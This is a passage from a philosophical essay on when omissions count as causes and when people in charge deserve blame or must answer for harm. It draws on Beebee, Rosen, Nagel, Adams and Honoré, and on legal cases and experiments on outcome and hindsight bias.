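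Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, illustrates the principle of abnormality with a woman called Flora, who normally waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. When she stops, they die. Her omission was unusual, whereas the other neighbours had never watered the orchids. But Beebee agrees with the legal scholar Jane Stapleton that what is unusual cannot explain every case. If a man ignores his dog's eye infection and the dog goes blind, we call his neglect a cause even if he has always been a terrible owner. A park ranger who fails to inspect a rotten tree on her first day has no habits to depart from, but she has a legal duty to inspect it. In both cases, we count the omission as a cause because the person was in charge of the dog or the tree, regardless of how they had behaved before.

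Some absences may also be causes without being abnormal. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that accounts like McGrath's fail for mechanisms that work by "double prevention", in which one thing removes another that was preventing an outcome. For example, pressing the handle of a sprung door withdraws the latch, and the door flies open. The latch's absence seems to be a cause, although the latch did exactly what it should. If this objection succeeds, an absence need not violate a standard to be a cause, though the gardener's omission could still be one.

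### Beebee's denial

Beebee thinks that omissions are never causes, because causation is a relation between events and an omission is the absence of an event. But she accepts that the orchids died *because* Flora did not water them. This explanation is true because it correctly implies that if Flora had watered them, the roots would have taken up water and the orchids would have lived. According to Beebee, "The orchids died because you did not water them" is also true, but it is a bad answer to someone who wants to know whom to blame. She thinks that people confuse causes with explanations and mistake irrelevant explanations for false ones.

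Beebee keeps norms out of causation mainly because she thinks they are too unsettled. Suppose Flora often does favours for her neighbours but always gives up after about a month. If she waters the orchids for thirty days and stops, is stopping normal? Beebee sees no principled way to decide, so on a theory like Hart and Honoré's there would be no fact about whether Flora's stopping caused the orchids' death. McGrath's rule that breaking one standard is enough would settle the case, because stopping breaks a thirty-day routine. But almost any omission departs from some pattern, so the rule may count as causes many of the omissions that McGrath wanted to exclude.

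McGrath has a better reply to the objection that causation is part of nature and cannot depend on human rules. Many of her standards, such as the one by which a heart is supposed to pump blood, have nothing to do with human purposes. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* also defends omissions as causes. It rejects several arguments for views like Beebee's, including the argument that we should believe in as few kinds of thing as possible.

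The choice between McGrath and Beebee matters less for questions about responsibility than it might seem. Both accept that the plant would have lived if any of a great many people had watered it, and both can say that people mention the gardener because of his job. McGrath thinks the job makes his omission a cause, while Beebee thinks it makes his omission the relevant explanation. On either view, people use a fact about who was in charge beforehand to pick out his omission from all the others.

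### Pens and a machine without oil

Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, tested whether norms affect ordinary judgments about causes. In one of their stories, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had, although both had done the same thing.

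Henne and colleagues tested whether norms affect causal judgments about omissions as they do judgments about acts, such as taking a pen. They recruited 82 Americans online and excluded 17 who failed a reading check or gave unusable answers. The remaining 65 read about a machine that broke down because neither of two people, Janet and Kate, had put oil in it. In one version this was Janet's job and nobody expected Kate to do it, while in the other Kate was Janet's backup. In the first version, 21 per cent of readers agreed that Kate's omission caused the breakdown, compared with 92 per cent in the second. About 95 per cent of each group said that Janet's omission caused it, so making Kate the backup did not make Janet's omission seem less of a cause.

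Participants in such studies may be guessing what the experimenter wants to hear. To reduce this risk, Henne and colleagues gave 136 people a memory test. Participants read a longer version of the story, which said that Kate's not putting in oil had "allowed" the machine to break down, and later filled in the missing verb. When Kate was the backup, 71 per cent wrongly remembered "caused" or a similar form, compared with 48 per cent when she had no duty. The difference supports the earlier result, but nearly half of the second group still made this mistake, so people do not reserve "caused" for omissions that break a norm.

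Henne and colleagues also tried to test Beebee's claim that people confuse causes with explanations. They gave 148 economics students a short test of reflective thinking and told them the story of the machine. Some students judged whether Kate's omission *caused* the breakdown, and others whether the machine broke down *because* she had not oiled it. On a scale from 1 to 14, average agreement was 10.73 for "caused" and 10.63 for "because", and more reflective students were no less willing to call the omission a cause. The researchers admit that failing to find a difference is weak evidence. It is even weaker here because Beebee expects most people to treat the two statements alike, and a student can be good at short puzzles without having thought about whether omissions are events.

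### Does this smuggle in blame?

These results may show only that people decide whom to blame and then call that person the cause. Knobe describes a view like this, in which people's underlying ability to judge causes is purely scientific but other factors interfere when they use it. If that is right, people in the pen study made a mistake, and a theory of causation should not copy it.

People may also be making no mistake, because in ordinary speech "caused" often means something close to "was responsible for". *Two types of typicality* defends this reading for statements about people. In *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers tested a related idea with a new version of the pen story. They recruited 126 people and excluded 55 who failed a comprehension check. The rest rated two statements on a seven-point scale. Average agreement that Professor Smith "caused the problem" was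 5.32 when the rules forbade him to take pens and 3.70 when they allowed it. Agreement that he "took a pen" hardly changed, at 5.82 and 5.97, even though taking something is also a way of causing a change.

Schwenkler and Sievers acknowledge that the two statements differ in other ways. Only the statement about causing the problem describes a further result, to which the assistant also contributed. They ran more experiments partly to address this, and in many cases the rules again made no difference to judgments that used a more specific verb. The exceptions were verbs that already sounded negative. This is good evidence against the claim that norms affect every causal judgment. It is less damaging to McGrath, whose theory covers only omissions. There is often no neutral verb like "took" for an omission, because the gardener may have spent that afternoon reading a novel.

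But people can single out an omission as a cause because it departs from a norm, even when no one is to blame. An alarm clock that fails to ring is one example. Another is Beebee's geranium, which survives a London winter because there is no frost. People mention the absence of frost because frost is usual there in winter, but they do not mention the absence of hungry koalas. A person can also be at fault without causing the outcome. If the nurse who slept through her checks had been looking after the patient with the clot, and no check could have revealed it, she would have been just as careless, but her sleeping would not have caused his death.

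A person in charge can also let something die without being at fault. Suppose the gardener stops to help an injured stranger on the hottest day of the year, as the teacher did for the cyclist, and the plants die because he did not water them. He could have watered them, and they were in his charge, but he is not at fault. His omission is still a cause on McGrath's theory, because it departs from one standard even though he followed a more important one.

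The worry about blame is still partly right. Stapleton discusses a drug with a harmful side effect that its manufacturer could not have foreseen. She thinks it would be silly to say that the failure to warn patients caused their injuries, but not if the manufacturer should have known of the risk. So before we call an omission a cause, we may need to ask what the person could reasonably have known, which we also ask when we judge fault. "He caused it" is therefore not fresh evidence that a person in charge is to blame. When we say that the gardener's neglect caused the plant's death, we already assume that watering it was his job, and we add that the plant would have lived if he had done it.

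The legal scholar Andrew Simester holds that omissions can be causes, but Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should treat them as causes at all. The alternative is to make omissions a separate ground for holding people responsible for results. This might be clearer, because a court could find separately that the gardener had a duty to water the plant and that watering would have saved it, without deciding whether his omission was a cause.

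Simester also holds that one person's failure to prevent a harm does not relieve another person of causal responsibility for it. If a vandal pours weedkiller on the plant and the gardener neglects to wash it off, the vandal has still killed the plant. On this view, whoever made an error still caused the resulting harm, even if a reviewer missed the error.

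## Blame after the fact

The gardener who stopped to help an injured stranger was not at fault when the plants in his charge died. So showing that a person was in charge of something and could have saved it is not enough to blame her.

### What blame requires

A person deserves blame only for a wrong or a lapse, and not always for those. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of a kleptomaniac who takes a chocolate bar. She acts wrongly, and the shopkeeper may well be indignant, but his indignation should probably fade once he learns that a disorder interferes with her self-control.

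Most philosophers think a person is blameworthy only if she had some control over what she did and some knowledge of it. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) defines control roughly as the action coming from the person's own ability to respond to reasons. A man who slaps his friend during a seizure has no such control. His friend can fairly ask why he did it, but she should not blame him once she hears the answer.

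It is harder to specify what the person has to know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Philosophers have suggested that John is to blame only if he was aware of four things: that he was starting the treadmill, that this was wrong (or at least that it had the features that made it wrong), that someone might get hurt, and that he could have done something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he did not know he was starting the treadmill, but this does not clear him if his ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he ignored a large warning sign above the button.

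John's beliefs do not have to amount to knowledge in a strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case of Rosen's in which a man called Dorfman, who wants to poison his wife, buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. This time the arsenic is real, and she dies. Dorfman had no good grounds for trusting the chemist, so he did not strictly know that it was arsenic, but he is as much to blame as if he had known.

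The harm must also follow from the lapse in the right way. In *Due Regard*, Bjornsson (2022) holds that a person is to blame for something bad only if her failure to meet the standards that apply to her explains it "in a normal way". Suppose a nurse forgets to lock the drugs cupboard, hurries back to do it, slips on a wet floor and knocks a visitor down. The visitor would not have fallen if she had remembered to lock the cupboard. But leaving a cupboard unlocked does not normally lead to injuries like this, so her forgetting does not make her to blame for his fall.

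### From charge to blame

When something goes wrong, people often blame whoever was in charge. This inference needs five premises. Let R be the person and G the good in her care:

1. R had charge of G.
2. G came to harm.
3. Something that R omitted would have prevented the harm.
4. The omission fell below the standard of care, which is the care that people can reasonably require of someone in R's position, judged by what she could have known at the time.
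5. R could have met that standard and has no excuse.

If all five are true, R is blameworthy for the harm to G. The first two are usually easy to establish, and an angry family or newspaper may not consider the other three.

Suppose the nurse who slept through her checks had a different patient, who began to bleed internally at 1:30 a.m. The 2 a.m. check would have shown his blood pressure falling, in time for a surgeon to save him. The nurse had rested well the day before, and nothing prevented her from staying awake. The patient died, and she is to blame for his death.

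If she had slept while looking after the patient with the clot, the third premise would be false, and she would deserve blame for sleeping but not for the death.

Suppose she stays awake and makes every hourly check, but the patient starts to bleed just after two and is dead by a quarter to three. Checks every ten minutes would have saved him. She had time to check that often, but the surgeon had asked for hourly checks, and a careful nurse would not have looked more often at a patient who seemed to be recovering well. The fourth premise is therefore false in this case. Rosen makes the same point with the example of a man who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. The man could have looked up the boundaries in the municipal office first, but watching carefully for signs was enough. The law of negligence requires only ordinary prudence, and Rosen thinks morality does too.

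The fifth premise is false if the nurse sets out to make the two o'clock check but faints from an illness she had no reason to suspect. The patient should have had the check, but the nurse could not have made it. She may also have an excuse for not doing something she could have done. If an intruder with a knife orders her to stay in her chair, she might be able to run past him, but nobody should blame her for being too frightened to try.

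A hospital can learn different things from the defences "I did everything I should have" and "I should have done more, but I couldn't". If a nurse who missed an hourly check offers the first, the hospital might ask whether hourly checks are frequent enough. If she offers the second because she had collapsed, it might ask why nobody noticed. If she missed the check because the patient in the next bed had stopped breathing, she has the first defence, because a careful nurse would have gone to him too.

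The five premises together are enough for blame, but the third is not always necessary. Van de Poel and Sand discuss three people who each pour some of a substance into a lake, unaware of one another. Any two portions are enough to poison it, so none of the three could have saved the lake by holding back. Yet all three seem to be to blame. The same problem arises with omissions. If rescuing a heavy swimmer takes two lifeguards and both are playing cards, neither could have saved him alone, but this is a poor defence for either. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the person's conduct would have made a difference in some possible situation. They concede that it may be too weak.

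### Harm by a stranger

People can also be to blame for harm to something that was never in their charge. Suppose a visitor to the ward unplugs a patient's breathing machine to charge his phone, although a label on the plug warns people not to touch it, and the patient dies. Nobody put the visitor in charge of the patient, but he is to blame for the death. Everyone has a duty not to endanger others carelessly, and he could have met that duty by leaving the plug alone.

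Being in charge makes a bigger difference to whether a person may be to blame for failing to act. If the visitor had only failed to notice that the patient's lips were turning blue, few people would blame him, but a nurse should have noticed. Both may be to blame for the same death, the visitor because he pulled out the plug and the nurse because she ignored the alarm. His carelessness does not reduce her blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

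### Having to explain

Before people decide whether a person in charge is to blame, they usually ask her to explain what happened. Van de Poel calls this kind of answerability "accountability" and describes two ways it can arise. She may have breached a duty, like the visitor who pulled out the plug, or neglected a forward-looking responsibility, like the nurse who slept. In either case, she must have the capacities of a moral agent, have done something wrong, and be causally connected to the harm.

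A person who breached a duty is accountable for a harm only if the breach caused it. If her responsibility was instead to make sure the harm did not happen, van de Poel thinks it is enough that she neglected this responsibility and the harm then happened. He considers also requiring that her neglect caused the harm, but finds this implausible. He adds that it may be hard to establish what would have happened if she had done her job.

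Being answerable for an outcome seems to require a weaker causal link to it than being blameworthy does. Suppose a nurse slept while her patient was dying of a clot. His family can fairly ask her to account for his death without first proving that she could have prevented it, because she was supposed to be watching him. But if she can show that no check would have revealed the clot, they should not blame her for the death.

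On van de Poel's account, an accountable person is also blameworthy unless she has a reasonable excuse. Aristotle recognized the two main kinds of excuse, ignorance and compulsion. The nurse who fainted and the nurse with a knife at her throat both have an excuse, but that doesn't make the family wrong to ask where she was at two o'clock. Van de Poel's wrongdoing condition is too strict for answerability in general, because a nurse who did nothing wrong may still owe a dead patient's family an account of the night.

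### Lapses that nobody noticed

The nurse who settles down to sleep knows that she is neglecting her patient, but many people who cause harm through carelessness do not realize they are doing so. Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?* gives the examples of a doctor who neglects to find out about her patient's allergies and prescribes a drug he is allergic to, and a teacher on a school trip to the beach who does not count the children properly and leaves one stranded as the tide comes in. Both are typical cases of negligence. In law, negligence means breaching a duty of care to someone and harming them as a result. Criminal courts often convict only if the negligence was "gross", or very serious.

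People may not deserve blame for things they never noticed. Rosen (2003) argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame for what she does only if she is to blame for her ignorance. On this view, the doctor is to blame for the prescription only if she is to blame for not knowing about the allergy.

To decide whether the doctor's ignorance is her fault, Rosen looks at what she did earlier, because people cannot simply choose what to believe. He thinks everyone has duties to guard against ignorance by asking questions, taking careful notes, and stopping to think (quoted in Harman 2011, *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*). On his view, ignorance is a person's fault only if it results from breaking one of these duties. The doctor broke one by never opening the patient's file, but Rosen's argument requires that she also be to blame for that. If she confused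 the patient with another man and sincerely thought she had read the right file the day before, she broke the duty unwittingly too, and we have to look for an earlier fault that led to the confusion.

The search can end only at a moment when she did something she knew she should not do, all things considered. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy have defended versions of the same argument, and they think unwitting wrongs very rarely begin this way. Rosen adds that it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell whether a particular wrong did. If they are right, most blame for unwitting lapses has no good basis.

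Rosen extends the argument to ignorance of right and wrong. In his 1999 notes he describes a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery. Rosen thinks the lord does wrong but is probably not to blame, because it would have taken a moral genius to see the case against slavery. Harman and others reply that blame depends on the *quality of will* behind an action, the regard or disregard for other people that the action shows. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows no regard for him, whatever she believes about slavery.

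### Hart, Raz and Sher

Hart answered similar doubts in a 1961 essay. If someone knocks over a vase and says "I just didn't think", people naturally reply "But you should have thought". Hart held that this reply is fair as long as the person had normal physical and mental capacities and a fair opportunity to use them. The mental capacities include remembering what has to be done and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. We say "He could not have helped it" about a man whose memory is defective, but Hart saw no reason to say it about everyone who fails to think. On his view, a doctor who could easily have remembered to open the file may be to blame even if she never knowingly did anything wrong.

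Rik Peels concedes more to Rosen than Hart does. He argues that people can be to blame because of beliefs they hold but are not thinking about at the time. The doctor, for example, believes she should ask about allergies even while her mind is on something else. Peels also doubts that weakness of will is so rare when people are gathering evidence. He seems right, since many people have known they ought to look something up and have not bothered.

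Joseph Raz discusses a driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car in front. He holds that people are responsible for what results from their powers of rational agency, even when those powers malfunction, as they do when something slips a person's mind. He therefore does not ask whether the driver could have remembered. But a person is not responsible if something has blocked or suspended those powers, as when she is asleep or drugged. She is also not responsible for failing at something outside her "domain of secure competence", the range of actions she can perform easily and without excessive effort. If the driver had early dementia and needed a superhuman effort to remember his brakes, he would not be responsible for forgetting them.

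Raz also explains why people might want others to hold them responsible for such failures. Our sense of who we are depends partly on what we are good at, and a driver who accepts responsibility for forgetting his brakes affirms that he can normally remember them. This applies especially well to someone who has been put in charge. A nurse asks other people to trust her competence with patients, so she cannot reasonably tell them that forgetting a patient had nothing to do with her.

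The American philosopher George Sher describes a mother, Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She has often done this before, and it has always taken a few minutes. This time she spends hours sorting out a muddle over a punishment and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She did nothing wrong in leaving the dog for a few minutes, and she does not dislike it, but Sher thinks she is to blame. As Lacey explains, he holds that people can be responsible for conduct they were unaware of, but only if there was evidence that the conduct was wrong, it fell below an acceptable standard, and it came from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are. Sher grants that someone deciding what to do cannot respond to something she is unaware of, but people who judge her afterwards can take more into account than she did.

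Hart, Raz and Sher all deny that blame for an unwitting lapse has to begin with a knowing wrong. Levy still holds that responsibility requires awareness, because he thinks only consciousness brings together the information from different parts of the brain that a person needs to respond fully to reasons. But he counts a person as aware of facts that are readily available to her, even if she is not thinking about them. Lacey argues that we can hardly decide which facts are readily available without asking what it was reasonable to expect her to know. If Lacey is right, Levy is closer to Raz and Sher than he admits.

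### Why she missed it

Greenberg develops an objection by Simester and thinks that Hart and Raz leave out the reason a person failed to notice a danger. If she had the capacity to notice it, it makes sense to ask whether she is to blame, but the answer also depends on *why* she did not. He compares a real couple with an imaginary one. In 1971 an American appeal court reviewed the manslaughter convictions of the Williamses, Native American parents whose small son had died from an infected tooth. They thought he only had toothache, and they were afraid that the authorities would take him away if they went to a doctor. The imaginary couple, Sam and Tiffany, are rich and well educated, and they fail to see how ill their child is because they are busy planning a party.

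Both couples were able to recognize the danger, so capacity alone does not seem to explain why one couple would be more to blame than the other. Greenberg thinks Sam and Tiffany are to blame because their failure shows how little they cared about their child, whereas the Williamses made a terrible mistake out of hope and fear. He therefore requires both capacity and a lack of proper concern for blame. On this view, Alessandra is not to blame for forgetting the dog, because even a conscientious person sometimes forgets things.

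Sher's readers may blame Alessandra only because the dog collapsed. Levy and Talbert argue that people who hear such stories infer from the bad result that the person did not care enough, and then blame her for not caring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites contrary evidence from Murray and colleagues, who found that people's judgments in forgetting cases depend mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, rather than on how much she seemed to care.

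For people in charge, Rosen's argument seems to me too lenient and Greenberg's view slightly so.

Looking after something includes keeping it in mind, so a babysitter who forgets that a child is in the bath has failed to do what she agreed to do, even if she is very fond of the child. But a single slip by a careful person deserves much less blame than a habit of not checking, and it may deserve none if the person was exhausted or someone had distracted them.

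### Conduct and results

Courts have long judged trustees, who look after money for other people, by how they acted rather than by how their investments turned out. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), a Massachusetts court considered a trust whose shares had lost much of their value. Harvard and a hospital, which were due to inherit the fund, wanted the trustees to cover the loss. Justice Samuel Putnam refused to order this. He wrote that no investment is completely safe ("Do what you will, the capital is at hazard") and held that a trustee must act faithfully and use the discretion of a prudent person managing his own affairs.

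English courts judge doctors in a similar way. In 1947 two men became paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in the same hospital. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and the court accepted that some of it had seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody knew of this risk at the time. Doctors did know of it by 1954, when the case, *Roe v Minister of Health*, reached the Court of Appeal. But Lord Justice Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the men lost their case.

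A trustee who had to pay for every loss would probably keep the money in the safest and least profitable investments. A surgeon whose reputation depended only on her patients' survival rate would have a reason to turn away the sickest patients. Results are still useful as evidence. If one surgeon's patients die twice as often as those of colleagues with similar cases, someone should find out why, but she may have been unlucky.

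### Two careless drivers

In his essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers how much luck of this kind should matter when someone *has* been careless. Suppose two drivers both neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one driver, who cannot stop in time and kills the child. The other driver meets nobody and gets home safely. They were equally careless, and neither controlled where the child went. Yet most people would blame the first driver far more, and he would blame himself more. Philosophers call this *resultant* moral luck because it concerns how things turn out.

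It conflicts with a principle that seems obvious on its own, which Sand words as "People are blameworthy only for things within their control". Nagel thought we could not easily give up either the principle or our reactions to the drivers.

Zimmerman's solution is to separate how *much* a person is to blame from how many things he is to blame *for*. The unlucky driver is to blame for careless driving and for a death, and the lucky driver only for careless driving, but neither is a worse person or deserves harsher criticism than the other. Likewise, the nurse who slept and whose patient recovered is not to blame for a death, but she was just as careless as if he had died.

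This solution preserves most, but not all, of what people want to say. English courts can imprison a driver for up to five years for causing death by careless driving, but can only fine and disqualify him if the same driving hurts nobody. Anyone who accepts Zimmerman's view has to defend this difference on other grounds, such as what the dead child's family can reasonably expect, or admit that it is unfair.

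### Judging care when the outcome is known

Even people who agree that only conduct matters may find it hard to ignore the result. Psychologists distinguish two errors. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when one knows everything the decision-maker knew. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was after it has happened.

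*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies of whether outcomes affect how people judge decisions. In the first, twenty students read about medical decisions, including one about a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision as better when he lived, although the odds were the same in both versions. In the studies where researchers asked, participants generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

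Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 692 people online and again found the effect. Professionals show the effect too. In a study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 real cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers gave some the true outcome and others an altered one. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

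Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied hindsight bias in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and 24 per cent said it should. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. Of these, 57 per cent said it had. A third group also judged the case in hindsight, after instructions designed to counteract the bias, but the instructions made no significant difference.

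Part of this shift may be reasonable, because a flood is some evidence that floods were more likely than they had seemed. But the standard of care depends on what the city could have known before the flood. Hindsight also does not distort every judgment. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) gave more than 900 American judges cases about whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search. Knowing that the search had uncovered evidence of a crime made little difference to the judges' rulings, perhaps because detailed legal rules guided them.

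A hospital that wants a fair opinion of a nurse's care can show her notes to a colleague without saying what happened to the patient. A court can rarely hide the outcome in this way, because there is usually no case unless somebody has been harmed.

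## Answering for an outcome without being at fault

A colleague who read the first nurse's notes without knowing that her patient had died of a clot would find nothing to criticize, and learning of the death should not change that opinion. But the family still want someone to tell them about the patient's last night, and people would think badly of the nurse if she went home without speaking to them. Because he was in her charge, she still has a duty to speak to them, even though she did nothing wrong.

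A person who answers for an outcome without being at fault may owe an explanation, an apology or repair. She may feel regret, and in some jobs she may lose her post. Some of these burdens are much heavier than others, so a good reason for asking her to explain herself may be far too weak to justify taking away her livelihood.

### The late dormitory

Adams argues that a person can be responsible for an outcome without being at fault. His main example is Ed, the contractor who agreed to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed plans sensibly and works conscientiously. Then an unlikely combination of strikes, accidents and bad weather holds up his suppliers and subcontractors, and on 15 August the building is far from finished.

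Adams thinks Ed owes the college an apology and an explanation. Depending on the contract, the college may also pay him less, however good his explanation is. If he had finished on time, nobody would have asked him to justify his efforts, because he had promised a building.

Ed signed the contract, but people sometimes agree to unfair terms, so Adams looks for other reasons the arrangement is fair. One is that the college has received less than it expected, because students cannot move in for the autumn term, and it is normal to pay less for something that is worth less. Another is that Ed "owns" the risks. He chose the subcontractors and scheduled the deliveries, and each choice carried some risk of delay that he could weigh against its advantages. In Adams's sense, someone who owns a risk also owns the result if things go badly. He adds that people tolerate one another's freedom to make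 such choices partly because those who make them are ready to bear some of the loss. So Ed's freedom to make these choices, which is part of what puts him in charge, also helps explain why he should pay.

Adams draws four general theses from cases like this:

1. People can be responsible for bad outcomes without fault mainly because they are often right to take a risk, and sometimes have to take it, even though it would be wrong to bring about the bad outcome on purpose.
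2. People can share the ownership of risks and the responsibility for outcomes, and often do.
3. If someone owes repair for an outcome that was not her fault, this is typically an extension of a responsibility she already had to achieve good outcomes, and prevent bad ones, in the same area.
4. Responsibility for outcomes gets most of its moral force from the fact that people count on one another for results, and need to.

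Every building project risks delay, but a contractor who deliberately delayed would be cheating his client. Ed's plumber shares the risk of delay, though only for the plumbing. Ed has to make up for the loss because he was in charge of finishing the building and the college had planned its term around his promise.

### The rough with the smooth

Ed also stood to make a profit. Hart's co-author Tony Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, argues that people cannot claim responsibility when things go well and disclaim it when they go badly. Someone who controls a situation from which he may gain or lose is entitled to any gain, so he must accept the risk of a corresponding loss. Lawyers developed this principle for sales, transfers of property and employers' liability, but Honoré thinks it is a general principle of justice. Ed would have kept the profit if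 the job had gone smoothly, so he cannot fairly ask the college to bear the whole loss when it does not. Adams adds that it would be equally unfair to make Ed bear the losses if the contract gave him no reasonable chance of a profit.

Honoré extends the idea to action in general. People have to act without knowing how things will turn out, so acting is a kind of bet. They get credit if it succeeds and discredit if it fails, though neither has to be moral. A footballer who misses an open goal is discredited as a footballer, and a party leader may lose an election through bad luck.

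Honoré also thinks that people need to accept their failures as their own. His example is Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. When the police first detained him, he wrote what he thought was a cleverly phrased letter asking the public prosecutor for his release. The authorities let him go and then used the letter to discredit him. Havel tried to explain his mistake away by pointing to the circumstances, and accepted full responsibility only five years later, when he was in detention again.

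This view may seem to suit people who usually succeed. Honoré replies that nobody can know in advance whether they will earn more credit than discredit, and that even people who often fail are partly protected because others must answer for harming them. He also thinks most people who often fail would rather have their actions treated as their own than be seen as objects that things happen to.

Adams accepts the link between risk and reward but is uneasy about the comparison with betting. In most bets one side wins what the other loses, whereas both Ed and the college would have gained from a dormitory that opened on time. He is more worried that forcing someone to make a large bet can be unjust even if the odds are fair. Suppose a small builder can get work only by accepting a penalty that would cost him his house, balanced by an equally large bonus. On average he loses nothing, but a month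 of rain could ruin him. Honoré's principle gives Ed a reason to bear some of the loss but does not determine how much.

The principle also gives little reason for the first nurse to pay anything, because she would have earned the same wages if her patient had recovered.

### Four ways to become responsible

Contracts and promises, like Ed's, are the first of four sources of responsibility that Adams describes. A second is doing something dangerous, such as driving. He quotes an example from Honoré's book *Responsibility and Fault*, in which a pedestrian carelessly darts into the road and a careful driver hits him. The driver must stop, send for an ambulance and help as best he can until it arrives. Any bystander should help too, but Adams thinks the driver's duty is clearer and stricter, because the driver was already responsible for protecting other people from his driving.

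The third route is being in charge of something dangerous. An employer has to help an injured worker recover even if the worker's own slip caused the injury. Everyone has moments of inattention, and one that would do little harm in a library can injure a worker's hand so badly in a sawmill that he loses it. Because the employer set up the work that made an ordinary mistake so dangerous, it is fair for him to bear some of the loss.

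Adams applies this to a case from the philosopher T.M. Scanlon. A city has to remove hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors while the trucks go past. One man forgets the warning, goes out to exercise and damages his lungs. Scanlon says that if the city did enough to warn him, he is fully responsible for what happened. Adams agrees that the man may have no right to blame the city, but thinks the city should still help him, because its project made forgetting much more dangerous than usual.

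Employers usually meet this responsibility by buying insurance, which Adams does not regard as a bribe to escape punishment. The insurer covers the cost of the injury, but it cannot protect an employer who has committed a crime from prosecution. An employer can therefore transfer much of his liability to an insurer, but not his blame.

Finally, people can answer for an outcome because they belong to a family or community. Parents who pay for damage done by their child may have raised the child well. Adams compares them to insurers who pay for messes that the child could not otherwise clean up. He was himself a young child when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He knew nothing of the bombs, but he had helped in the family's "victory garden" and thought of himself as an American. He believes he must say "We dropped atom bombs" rather than "They dropped atom bombs".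 He does not blame himself, but he thinks he should be willing to share burdens such as taxes if his country has to act, and humble enough not to turn the victims' story into one about his own innocence.

His own thesis about repair does not fit this example very well. Ed was in charge of the dormitory before it was late, but a small boy was never responsible for preventing the bombing. If he owes anything, it must be because he belongs to the nation that carried it out, which is a different reason from having been in charge of something that went wrong.

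### Agent-regret

In *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may deeply regret the child's death, but the driver regrets that *he* killed the child, which Williams called *agent-regret*. Guilt is also about one's own action, but Wojtowicz's *The Purity of Agent-Regret* distinguishes it from agent-regret by fault. A drunk driver can feel guilty about driving drunk even if he gets home safely, while the careful lorry driver has nothing to regret unless he hits someone.

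On the usual account, which Gardner shares, the driver regrets his part in the child's death because he regrets the death. Wojtowicz argues that people can regret what they did without regretting the result. He imagines a member of a firing squad who believes that the convict deserved to die and still regrets having killed him. Firing squads have often loaded one rifle with a blank or a wax bullet, so that each man could think he had not fired a fatal shot. The practice would be pointless if the men minded only about the convict's death. A sceptic may suspect that the rifleman secretly thinks the execution was wrong. That objection is harder to make to Wojtowicz's other example, in which a driver accidentally kills a man he hates and regrets killing him, but is glad that the man is dead.

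Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, asks whether it is rational for a driver to feel anything like self-reproach if he was sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed, and so plainly not at fault. Adams suggests an answer in discussing Nagel's example of a man who tries to rescue a woman from a burning building and accidentally drops her from a twelfth-storey window. A good rescuer wants the woman to be safe, but he also wants to be the one who gets her out safely. If he felt only what the onlookers felt, we would suspect that he had not much wanted to save her himself. On this view it makes sense for him to feel terrible about his own part in her death, although guilt would not be quite appropriate. The first nurse was also trying to bring her patient through safely, and it would be odd if his death upset her no more than it upset the hospital's accountant.

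Other people may expect someone who causes harm by accident to feel regret, but they can't order her to, and they also have to decide how to treat her. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues for finding ways to respond to such people without blaming them, and draws on tort law and restorative justice. Friends who tell the lorry driver "It wasn't your fault" are right, but he may already know that, and he still regrets that he killed a child.

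### Strict moral answerability

What the driver owes other people is separate from what he feels. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls a person morally answerable if others can intelligibly ask for her reasons for what she did. An eyewitness, by contrast, only reports what happened. Kiener then gives a sufficient condition for being morally answerable for a harm, which is that the person caused it and had a prospective obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Because this condition does not require fault, he calls the result *strict* moral answerability.

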